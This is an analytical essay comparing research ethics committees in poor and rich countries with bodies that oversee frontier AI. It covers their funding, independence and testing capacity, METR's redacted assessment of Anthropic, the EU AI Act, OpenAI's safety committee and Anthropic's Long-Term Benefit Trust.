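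At the Mozambican committee, more than 90% of protocols needed further information or corrections before approval. Sacarlal and colleagues, who studied their own committee, list no rejections. But the researchers behind 35 of the 309 protocols had not yet answered the committee's questions. Some were probably slow, since researchers took 36 days on average to reply. Others may have given up, in which case the committee had stopped their studies without formally rejecting them. One of the three Kyrgyz applications sent back for redesign was also never resubmitted.

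Some of the changes that committees request matter much more than others. In one Kyrgyz study, researchers planned to interview health workers about failings at their workplaces, and the research team included employees of the same organisations. The committee told the researchers to promise that nobody would use the results to punish staff, and to keep the results for individual workplaces away from supervisory bodies. Interviewees could have lost their jobs without those protections. In Mozambique, missing information and contradictions between sections held up applications, but so did grammar and spelling mistakes. A committee that corrects spelling in every protocol will have a high rate of requested changes but may protect nobody. The number of changes is therefore not a much better measure than the number of rejections, unless someone also looks at what the changes were.

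### The same faults in rich countries

Committees in rich countries have similar faults, so one could argue that low capacity is not the cause. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* reports that 25 French committees rejected only 16 of the 1,143 protocols on record for 1994, or 1.4%. Kass and colleagues cite an American study that found "serious concerns" about the quality of 14% of reviews, and many other studies in which different committees reached different conclusions about the same research.

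Poverty does not explain everything. American committees had more money than Ethiopian ones and still concentrated on consent documents, so extra funding probably would not change that. Capacity can still matter, though. The French committees asked for changes to 69% of the protocols they approved, and a hospital in Paris can find a geneticist more easily than one in Addis Ababa. Poor institutions also have more reason to welcome a study that brings jobs and equipment. For AI oversight, the faults that persist in rich countries deserve particular attention, because the bodies that test the most advanced AI are mostly in rich countries.

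### Staff and testing time at AI oversight bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has a smaller caseload than the committee with 600 protocols. By late 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested about 30 models in two years. Some of its senior people came from leading AI companies, so a lack of basic training is not a plausible explanation if it misses something.

AI testers are also short of time, but for a different reason. A committee member can read a whole protocol to learn what the researchers intend to do, whereas testers have to find out what an AI model can do by trying, and if they find no dangerous ability, they may not have tried hard enough. Tests also take longer to build, run and grade as models take on longer tasks. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and warned that more effort would probably have drawn better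 performance out of the model. If five people had worked on it full-time, they would have had 600 hours, which is 10,000 times the 3.6 minutes in the committee example, but even that may not have been enough.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Even a skilled team would have missed them if it had only three weeks. Volunteers on ethics committees run out of time because they have other jobs, so paying them for their hours could help. For AI evaluators, the developer sets the time limit by deciding when access begins and when the model is released. More staff would let them run more tests at once, but would not extend the testing period.

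There are also far more AI models than anyone could test in depth. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than two million, though most are variants of a much smaller number. An ethics committee is supposed to review every study under its authority, so when it has too many, each gets less attention. A testing institute can instead choose a few important models and examine them properly. When it has too many to test, the result is that some models go untested by anyone outside the company that made them, rather than being approved hastily.

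The shortage of specialists applies most directly to countries that import AI. The international network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in November 2024 had ten members, and Kenya was the only one in Africa. An official elsewhere who has to judge a foreign company's test results is in much the same position as the committee member in Addis Ababa who wondered about the blood samples. For now, few such officials have to approve a model before its release, so they have little to rubber-stamp. That would change if their governments introduced licences for AI systems without hiring anyone who could assess the applications.

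Deference could easily affect a company's own board. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, the four members were a machine-learning professor, the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a lawyer. The group was more varied than an Egyptian committee made up almost entirely of doctors, but the general and the lawyer would presumably have to rely on the professor, or on OpenAI's own staff, to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good, though they would not need to defer on how much risk the public should bear.

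The number of models this committee has blocked is a poor measure of its work, for the same reason that approval rates are misleading in medical research. Changes made to models before or after release are more informative, and there is some evidence of them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. But these examples come from OpenAI, which had little reason to publicise warnings it had ignored.

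## What happens when a committee depends on the people it reviews?

A research ethics committee needs an administrator, an office and somewhere to keep its files. In poor countries, the people most willing to pay for these often want the committee to approve a study. Kass and colleagues found that three of the 12 African committees in their survey had no operating funds. Of the other nine, six relied wholly or partly on fees from researchers, two had government money and one had money from a foreign agency. One committee had no stationery, no computers and no office. Another started with $200 for stationery from a foreign investigator, whose studies it might later have had to review.

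### What committees depend on

Review fees are the most visible form of dependence. The committees in that survey charged from $5 for a student's proposal to $585 for an industry study. COHRED's *Planning for Financial Sustainability*, a guide from the non-profit Council on Health Research for Development, cites a later survey of 22 committees in East Africa, which found that the fee for an international clinical trial could reach 10% of the study's budget. Nine of the 22 had no annual budget, and the smallest budget among the rest was $3,000. Committees that relied on fees alone had the smallest budgets, so they could least afford to lose a paying applicant.

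A committee can be more reluctant to risk losing a foreign grant than a fee, because one grant may pay for its computers and training for years. The guide suggests that few people would want to upset a donor that both funds the committee and sponsors research it reviews. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, trains committee members in Africa and pays for trials there.

A committee that charges nothing still belongs to an institution that wants research income. One of the professionals in the 2004 survey said that protocols bring in money, and that members sometimes held back questions so that a project could pass review quickly. Another thought that the community members on committees were reluctant to reject studies that would create jobs. These members are supposed to see a study as a participant would, but their neighbours may be hoping to work on it.

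Medicines create a harder problem, because refusing a trial can leave patients without treatment. Kim, Oleribe and colleagues (2017), in *A time for new north–south relationships in global health*, recount the dispute over zidovudine, a drug that had cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV from 25.5% to 8.3% in an American and French study. Later trials in poorer countries looked for a cheaper way to use it, and most gave the comparison group a placebo. Critics said the researchers should have compared two active treatments.

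Suppose a committee received a plan for such a trial with 1,000 infected women, in a country that could not afford the drug. If the cheaper course worked as well as the original, the 500 treated women would have about 86 fewer infected babies than they would without the trial. The committee could demand treatment for all 1,000, but the sponsor might then go elsewhere and nobody would get the drug. Honest, well-trained members who think the design is wrong could still vote for it.

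Committees also depend on sponsors for information. Members reviewing a new drug learn about its side effects mostly from the sponsor's summary of earlier studies. After approving a trial, they need money to visit it and check whether researchers are following the protocol. COHRED's guide points out that a committee without such checks relies entirely on the investigators' goodwill.

### Paying for a yes

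One committee in the 2004 survey charged 1% of a study's budget "once funded". Suppose it reviews a $1.6 million study, the size of the US grant for the Guinea-Bissau trial, and the funder won't release any money without ethics approval. The committee would receive its $16,000 fee only if it approved the study. That fee is more than five times the $3,000 annual budget of the East African committee.

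Suppose the committee instead charges a flat $364 on submission, the fee COHRED lists for an ordinary review in Guinea-Bissau. It gets $364 whether it approves or rejects the study, so the reward for approval falls from $16,000 to zero. Charging 1% on submission would also remove the reward, because the problem is that payment depends on approval. If the funder had committed the money before the committee met, even the original 1% charge might not reward approval.

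A committee that charges a flat fee still has a reason to keep its customers. With 40 studies a year at $364 each, it would earn $14,560. If it became known for strictness and ten studies went elsewhere the next year, it would lose $3,640, a quarter of its income. One of Kass's colleagues described "IRB shopping", in which investigators take a rejected protocol to a different committee. In Scientific American's *Outsourcing Medical Studies--and Ethical Quandaries--to Africa*, Adnan Hyder, who co-wrote the survey, said that sponsors might also move projects to more lenient countries. But the loss is smaller than $16,000, and members don't know when they vote whether it will happen.

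If Guinea-Bissau's committee still charged the listed rates in 2025, the hepatitis B trial would have brought it a few hundred dollars, so the fee is an unlikely explanation for the approval. But according to the guide, the committee had no direct government support, so it may have had other reasons to keep foreign researchers happy.

### Does dependence change decisions?

Most of the evidence is testimony. People told Kass and colleagues about rubber-stamping for foreign money, unasked questions and reluctant community members. They knew their committees well, but they were describing other people's motives, and the survey did not compare decisions made under different kinds of funding. Kim and colleagues write that funders, universities and governments may put pressure on committees, but they do not measure how often the pressure works.

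COHRED takes a more favourable view of fees. It says that committees in the United States, Europe and several African countries have charged them, and that it knows of no reports of compromised review. This is weak reassurance, because a member who lets a doubtful study through to protect the budget is unlikely to report it and may not realise that money influenced the decision. COHRED also has an interest in committees having money to spend, since it developed RHInnO Ethics, an online review system that the guide recommends.

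In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested review boards' decisions directly. Its investigators invented a surgical gel and submitted a fake trial of it to three commercial boards, which depend on fees from the people whose studies they review. One board approved the trial and two refused it. Fees evidently did not force a board to approve, but three boards are too few to tell whether fees made approval more likely.

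A better test would be to give the same flawed protocol to many committees, some of which earn more if they approve it. A country that changed from success fees to flat fees could also compare how many serious problems its committees caught before and after.

### The American cuts

COHRED could find only two funders that systematically supported ethics committees themselves in Africa: a European partnership for clinical trials (EDCTP) and the NIH's Fogarty International Center. Fogarty paid for the Johns Hopkins programme whose trainees described their committees in the 2004 survey. Six of those 12 committees had received training only because a trainee came home and provided it. The programme admitted three Africans a year, so even a small cut could have left several committees without anyone to train them.

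The United States sharply reduced foreign research funding in 2025. In January, a freeze on foreign aid interrupted clinical trials funded by its development agency, USAID, in some cases while participants still had experimental drugs or devices in their bodies. In May, the NIH stopped issuing awards in which an American institution passed money to a foreign partner, until it had a new system for tracking the payments. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have closed the Fogarty center, but Congress had to agree.

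The surveys described so far all predate these events, so they cannot show how many committees lost staff, training or income. The likely effects depend on how a committee is funded. If half the 40 studies in the earlier example disappeared, fee income would fall from $14,560 to $7,280, but the administrator's salary would stay the same. The committee would also have extra work, because participants in an interrupted trial still need someone they can ask about who will remove an implant or treat a side effect. A committee with a public budget would have the same extra work but could still pay its administrator.

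A committee that loses a funder also depends more on those that remain. Members who could risk offending one of five sponsors may be more cautious when there are only two. The cuts may therefore have made some committees more dependent on foreign money, even though they receive less of it.

### Better ways to pay

The easiest remedy is to charge for the review whatever the outcome, at a published price that depends only on the work involved. COHRED also advises committees not to handle the money themselves and to keep the institution's chief executive and finance manager off the committee. These measures cost almost nothing and remove the most obvious incentive to approve, but they don't help a committee whose researchers cannot afford any fee.

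A hospital or university can instead take a share of every research grant it receives and use part of that money to pay for the committee. COHRED thinks this may be the best arrangement where the institution manages its money well, but often it doesn't. According to the guide, African institutions seem to use their committees to obtain income from grants and then fail to give the committees an adequate share.

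Pooled levies make a committee less financially dependent on the researchers it reviews. Sponsors pay into a national or regional fund, which then gives each committee a budget. If 20 committees share the fund equally and one turns away a sponsor who would have paid $364, that committee loses only about $18. The fund should not pay committees according to how many studies they attract, because that would restore their financial incentive to keep sponsors.

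Several people who read the guide before publication pointed out that money from national charges can end up in the general budget, where the government may spend it on something other than research ethics. Levies can also add up. If each of five countries charged 10% of a trial's total budget, half the budget would go on ethics review.

The remaining option is for governments to pay from taxes, and the usual objection is that poor states will not do it. Some evidence supports that objection. In six of the 14 West African countries in COHRED's table, the national committee had no direct government support. Benin had set aside 20 million CFA francs, or about $36,000, but its committee had difficulty obtaining the money. One professional in the 2004 survey expected poor countries to avoid creating committees unless required to.

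The objection is less persuasive against a levy on foreign sponsors, since the government would not have to take money from clinics or schools. The levy could also be small, as a $36,000 committee budget is a little over 2% of the cost of one $1.6 million trial. But the government would still have to pass the money on to the committees, and it can use control of their budget to influence them. COHRED concludes that every source of income brings some conflict of interest, which a committee could avoid only by "taking no money from anyone and meeting in the open air". It recommends several sources of income, a budget agreed in advance and public accounts.

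### Who pays the people who test AI?

The independent evaluator METR does not charge the companies it assesses. METR says it is funded by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR is not in the position of a committee that needs $364 from its next applicant, so the lesson about success fees does not apply to it.

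The same problem could affect evaluators that work for paying clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the organisations that already assess its models or safety practices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Accenture also sells services built on Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. An unfavourable finding could cost Accenture far more than an evaluation fee, although nobody has shown that this affected its work.

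METR depends on developers for access to the models it uses in its evaluations and other research. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given it free use of their models. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. This arrangement lets the evaluators see far more than outsiders can, but Anthropic can end it.

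### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help to build better models might improve them faster than anyone can check them. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staffing, AI use and computing power. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of a model.

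*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access Anthropic gave METR exceeded METR's expectations. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, and the public still has no independent answer.

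Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

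METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

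Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

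Publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could shorten the time everybody has to prepare, so commercial secrecy and public safety favour the same redactions here. An outsider who cannot see the missing passages cannot tell which purpose each redaction served.

METR had partly protected itself by keeping control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell that the November assessment was unusually hard to check.

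### Did access buy a favourable verdict?

METR's published work suggests that it did not. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

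The same inquiry showed the value of access. Anthropic had said in its public August report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read the private report could know how close the estimate was to two.

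This record does not rule out subtler influence. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Like committee members who hold back a question, evaluators could avoid requests that a company might dislike, and a published report would not reveal the requests they never made. METR's large reserves of donated money would not help with this.

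A research ethics committee can withhold its approval if a sponsor will not supply the safety data. METR has no such power, and a developer that dislikes its questions can choose a different evaluator next time.

### When the law requires testing

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority some of the power that METR lacks. It requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave. The companies can do this themselves, but the European Commission may also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

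By comparison, Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not give an evaluator a right to any particular document. Under the European law, the Commission decides what to ask for, and a company cannot simply drop a question midway.

Compulsory access would not necessarily let the public see more. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so it might well withhold the same evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. But officials with the power to act on that evidence would have seen it. The law applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it is less clear how far it covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Some of METR's most useful data concerned such internal models.

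The US Congress could obtain the evidence in another way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any assessment. With a subpoena, Congress would not have to accept redactions, but it would get documents about only one company at one moment, and its members would still need somebody like METR to explain them.

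## How do host institutions and governments influence their own committees?

A committee with a secure public budget can still lack independence. Its members may work for the hospital whose studies they review, or owe their seats to a minister who wants a trial to go ahead. This is usually called capture, which means that an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees or those who appoint it. Sponsors can capture a committee through fees and grants, but a better fee system does little to prevent capture from within, which works through appointments, careers and friendships.

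Nyika and colleagues surveyed 31 committees in 18 African countries for the African Malaria Network Trust, a non-profit that sponsors malaria vaccine trials and trains ethics committees. Surveyors interviewed each committee's chair or administrator in person. Ten institutional committees drew every member from their own institution, and 77% of all the committees relied on money from their hosts. Of the 345 members, 38% had no training in research ethics, which must make it harder for them to argue with a senior colleague.

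In the survey, 11 of 30 respondents said pressure from researchers hindered their committee's work, while only three named pressure from sponsors. Some of those researchers may have been outsiders, so the figure may include more than pressure from colleagues. Only four of the 30 said their committee was not completely independent, and none of the 27 who answered a question about biased members said their committee had any. These last two results are only weakly reassuring because the respondents ran the committees.

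### Who gets a seat

A 2002 decree created Burkina Faso's national committee and declared it independent. But according to Sambiéni, seven of its nine members represent ministries, including three who represent the health ministry. The other two represent the professional bodies of doctors and pharmacists. The committee reports to the health ministry, which also provides what money and equipment it has. A valid meeting needs six members, so the ministries' representatives could approve a study without the doctors' and pharmacists' representatives present.

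In the Congolese committee that Sambiéni describes, seven of the 15 seats go to holders of particular posts, including two advisers to the health ministry, two vice-deans and the director of the national biomedical research institute. If members lose their seats when they lose their posts, the ministry can change the committee by replacing its advisers. The other eight members come from groups such as lawyers, pastors, the media and the police. Gaza's committee consists of physicians, hospital administrators and paramedical staff. The committee at the private university in Lima is formally autonomous, but 21 of its 29 members come from the university.

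These arrangements give insiders the opportunity to steer decisions, but they aren't evidence that insiders did so. Sambiéni's own study was a poor test of this, since a French charity sponsored it and none of the four institutions had much to gain. At all four, he found that nobody checked on researchers after approval or assessed how the research had affected participants, and that committees were remote from the people they were meant to protect. That remoteness makes capture more likely, because members may meet the dean every week without ever meeting a participant.

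Some institutions also put their own managers on the committee. One African professional who described their committee to Kass and colleagues complained that institutions often chose people from "top management" who might lack the skills or the time. Managers' rank can also discourage dissent. A junior doctor who thinks a trial is too risky may keep quiet if the hospital's deputy director, who has a say in her promotion, has just praised it.

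### Reviewing a colleague's study

All 12 committees in that survey required recusal, meaning that members had to withdraw when their own protocol came up. If a committee has 11 members who each submit one study a year, each member leaves the room once and votes on ten studies by fellow members. Recusal stops members from approving their own work, but they still judge colleagues who will soon judge them. One of the professionals described unease about objecting to fellow members' protocols, for fear of "being labeled unfriendly".

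Committees can extend recusal to everyone in the researcher's department, but then they may lose the members who understand the study. One committee sent protocols to a department other than the researcher's for review, even when that department had less expertise. In a small country, the few specialists in a disease may all have trained or worked together, so a strict recusal rule could exclude every competent reviewer.

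Sambiéni's team benefited from friendships of this kind. A teacher at the University of Kinshasa told them he knew several committee members and would make sure approval came as soon as possible. A colleague also helped reduce their review fee. These favours may not have affected the committee's judgement of the study, but a member who has promised a friend a quick approval will find it awkward to refuse.

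### Pressure from governments

Governments have their own reasons to want a study approved, especially in an emergency. *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salamanca-Buentello, Katz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed committee chairs or their delegates in 48 countries. About 34% of those in low- and middle-income countries reported outside pressure to approve or reject studies, compared with 14% in high-income countries. The comparison is mostly with Britain, where 93 of the 130 respondents from high-income countries lived. The pressure came from governments and other sources, and the most common demand was to hurry. One respondent said institutional authorities who favoured or sponsored certain studies treated the committee as an obstacle.

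A government can also weaken oversight by failing to appoint the people who provide it. South African law required the health ministry to appoint a national council to guide the country's research ethics committees, but there was no council during the first waves of COVID-19. *Exploring views of South African research ethics committees on pandemic preparedness* quotes a committee chair who asked, if the council is not there, "then why should anyone else care?" Another chair said there was nobody to fall back on if a problem arose.

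### Do outside and lay members make a difference?

Outside members and lay members address different problems, though people often treat them as the same safeguard. An outside member does not work for the institution, so its director cannot block her promotion. A lay member has no scientific training and is supposed to see a study more as a participant would. A hospital's accountant is a lay member, but the director can still block his promotion. A pharmacologist from another city has scientific training and doesn't work for the hospital, so she is probably more likely than the accountant to spot a dangerous dose and say so.

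Countries differ widely in how many lay or outside members they require on ethics committees. Around 2010, England required a third of members to be lay people, while the United States required only one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, according to *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* proposed reserving a quarter of seats for lay members and another quarter for community members, because scientists and clinicians often intimidated the one or two community members a committee had.

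*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies, more than half of them wholly or partly American or British. It found little evidence about which mix of members and training makes a committee most effective. Members who were neither scientists nor employees of the institution mostly focused on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists for the rest. Many did not see themselves as advocates for participants. In a 1986 survey, such members ranked representing participants fairly low among their duties.

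Lay members do not always defer. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites a study of 28 non-scientists on the ethics boards of the US National Institutes of Health, who said they contributed actively and other members listened. Their counterparts at academic health centres felt ill-prepared and not respected. Even the NIH members mostly saw the consent form as their main responsibility, and their feeling heard does not show that they changed any decisions.

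How a committee describes a lay member's job may matter as much as who does it. One study in Tumilty's review compared non-scientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards, which researchers consult about local concerns. The committee members thought of themselves as people without expertise, while the advisers thought of themselves as experts on their community. If a committee asks a lay member whether people in her district could refuse the study's free medicine, she may know the answer better than the scientists do.

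### Fixed terms, legal protection and published decisions

Fixed terms make it harder for a director or minister to remove someone after an unwelcome vote. Staggered terms also make it slower to replace a majority. If a third of a nine-member committee leaves each year, a new minister can replace three members in the first year and must wait until the second to reach the five needed for a majority. But members who hope for another term still have a reason to please whoever grants it. In Burkina Faso, terms last three years and are renewable. In the Congolese committee, they last five years and can be renewed only once, so a member in a second term has less reason to please whoever grants renewals.

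A legal basis helps if members can use it to refuse. Some respondents to the COVID-19 survey said their committees had used written pandemic policies to resist outside pressure. One committee resisted its government over a locally made COVID-19 test, trials of locally developed ventilators, and a vaccine trial that would have given some people a placebo although six vaccines already had emergency authorisation. This is the clearest case of such resistance in these studies, but it is one respondent's account and does not show whether the committee was able to resist because of its written rules, its chair's courage or a weak minister.

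If committees published their decisions, outsiders could check whether they treat their own members' studies more leniently than other people's. At present, even researchers with access to the files often cannot check this. Kudaibergenova and Jain could not have checked the Kyrgyz committee for conflicts of interest, because so many reviewers' names were missing from its records. Burkina Faso's committee meets in private and sends a yearly report to the minister, who is not impartial.

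One argument for keeping individual votes secret is that a doctor who fears seeming unfriendly in a closed meeting is unlikely to be bolder if the whole hospital can read how she voted. A committee could still publish its reasons and the names of members who took part or withdrew. The arguments for publishing decisions and for fixed terms are sensible, but none of these studies compares a committee's decisions before and after either change.

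### When an independent committee is wrong

Safeguards against interference protect bad committees as well as good ones. If members have secure terms, their own budget and the final say over trials, nobody can easily correct them when they approve a dangerous one through ignorance or friendship. A government therefore needs some power over a committee, even though it can abuse that power.

The power to overrule a committee's rejection of a study is more dangerous than the power to stop studies, because a government that wants a quick vaccine would be most tempted to overrule members when they had the strongest reasons to object. A minister who suspends an approved trial, as Guinea-Bissau's did, may delay useful research, but he does not expose anyone to an experiment that the committee thought unsafe. In Burkina Faso, the health ministry can send inspectors to a clinical trial, who can recommend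 suspending it or stopping it immediately.

Committees can also be wrong to reject a study. A researcher in Peru told Sambiéni that a bishop chaired the committee there and was especially demanding about studies of unwanted pregnancy and abortion. The committee approved Sambiéni's study, but a chair with the same views and less restraint could block research that might save women's lives. Letting researchers take a rejected protocol to another committee would also weaken justified rejections. It would be better to let them appeal to a court or an independent panel that did not request the study and must publish its reasons.

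### Review boards inside companies

Companies began setting up their own committees to review AI well before today's most capable models existed. Google announced an outside advisory council in 2019 and disbanded it within a week, after criticism of its membership. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, attribute the failure to secrecy about how Google chose the members and to the lack of a structure giving the council authority.

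*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews, held between July and September 2023, with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them had a board at work that reviewed algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five of the boards, all in health or finance, could stop a project. The boards at the technology company and the government body could only advise.

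Most of the boards consisted of the organisation's own specialists, such as clinicians, privacy officers and people who manage financial risk. Only the government board was said to include representatives of industry and non-profits. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that colleagues thought such oversight lost money by slowing development. Six said support from leaders was important to success, and one of them said, roughly, that people care about what their boss cares about.

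The cause is the same as in a hospital. The people who review a project depend for their jobs on an organisation that wants it to go ahead. One interviewee said that staff who worked on responsible AI were often among the first to lose their jobs, because the usual performance measures did not count harm they had prevented. Nobody could say clearly what success would look like, and one person judged it by the absence of public failures. The sample was small, though, and the interviewers chose people who did technical work over those in leadership. The boards also mostly reviewed tools for hospitals and banks, so the study provides little direct evidence about the developers of today's leading models.

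### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he would lead a new safety committee. This was like putting a hospital director in charge of reviewing the hospital's research. He left the committee that September, apparently because of concern about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024).

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses its own members, as is usual for a foundation, and can appoint and remove the company's directors. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and in late 2025 every member of the four-person committee except its chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a delayed release could reduce the value of its investment. Committee members are therefore in much the same position as university employees judging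 a study that would bring their university money.

Accounts of the committee's power vary. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), the committee could halt the release of systems it found unsafe. Kolter described being able to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, had the power to delay releases, and that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations. If managers choose what goes into those briefings, the committee could miss a reason to stop a release even if it has the power to do so.

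In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. His expertise probably lets him question a safety test more closely than a retired general could, but he will be judging the work of a former employer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. Recusal here, as in an African university department, takes an expert away from the work he knows best.

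Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever overruled management. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The best-known decision against OpenAI's management came from an earlier board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and he later joined the safety committee. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff, so a committee that blocked an important model might also need staff support as well as formal authority.

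### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets a separate body, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trustees have no shares in the company. In 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, whom Anthropic (2026) introduced as part of a check on how it develops AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

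Anthropic's trustees are better protected from financial pressure than OpenAI's committee, whose parent foundation holds shares. Investors can influence a committee even when no one pays it for an approval. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, an article on biomedical research in China, reports that the ethics committees of private medical institutions are susceptible to investor pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on Anthropic's arrangements. Trustees without shares have less reason to give in, although the directors they appoint must still deal with shareholders.

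Anthropic's management has some influence over who holds these positions. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company. They serve one-year terms, which are short for an ethics committee, so a trustee who displeases the others could soon lose the position. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee had two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

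The trust can also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. If its three appointees had disagreed with the other three directors, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote. The trust can fill the empty seat itself, whereas South Africa's committees had to wait for their minister.

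The trust's influence over a particular model is harder to establish. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the company's leaders. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine *Bilanz*, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. There is no publicly known case in which the trust, or the directors it appointed, blocked a release that management wanted. Management may have pursued only releases that the trust and those directors would have accepted, or the disagreements may have stayed private.

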